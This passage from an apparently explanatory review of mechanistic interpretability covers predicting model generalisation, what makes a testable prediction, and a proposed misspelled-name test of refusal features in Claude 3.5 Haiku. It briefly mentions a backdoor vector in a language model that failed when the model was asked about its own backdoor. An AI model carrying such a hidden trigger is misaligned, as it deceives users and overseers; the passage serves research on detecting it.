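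*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on the same question. Given a difficult maths problem that a model has solved, entrants must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations reached 58 percent accuracy and a method based on its confidence reached 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points. They are baselines for the competition, but they suggest that prediction is much harder when nobody has worked out the mechanism first. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for current interpretability.

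### What a testable prediction states

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers may extend mechanistic explanations beyond the evidence for them, and argues that these explanations should produce testable hypotheses. A testable prediction about a component needs a condition, an expected size and a set of inputs that could refute it.

The condition has to be precise enough that someone else could use it to sort new inputs before running the model. It should also state whether it applies to the component's output or to its effect, because a later component that responds to the output differently depending on context can change the effect while the output stays the same. The predicted size of the effect matters because a prediction that a head "will be involved" is hard to refute. The known circuit for the "Mary and John" task would have satisfied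 such a prediction while overstating the model's lead by a factor of 2.6.

Researchers should choose the inputs that could refute a hypothesis, and the pass mark, before seeing any results. Gao and Gao did this for their softmax formula, so its failure on longer prompts was clear. Xun went further and archived every threshold and the wording of every possible conclusion in advance. Some inputs should also differ in kind from the training examples. The backdoor vector worked on about 100 percent of familiar prompts but failed when researchers asked the model about its own backdoor.

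A researcher could test the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way by choosing 20 athletes whose sport the model names correctly and misspelling each name until the "known entity" features fall below a tenth of their usual activity. They might predict that the "can't answer" features will reach at least half of their activity on invented names, and that the model will decline at least 90 percent of the questions. If it declined 14 or fewer of the 20, the prediction would fail, since a true rate of 90 percent would produce so few refusals only about 1 percent of the time.

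The test also needs misspellings that look just as odd but leave the "known entity" features active. If refusal is a default that recognition normally switches off, the model should still answer questions containing these misspellings. If it declines them too, the odd spelling may be triggering the refusals directly, and the result would not support the default explanation.
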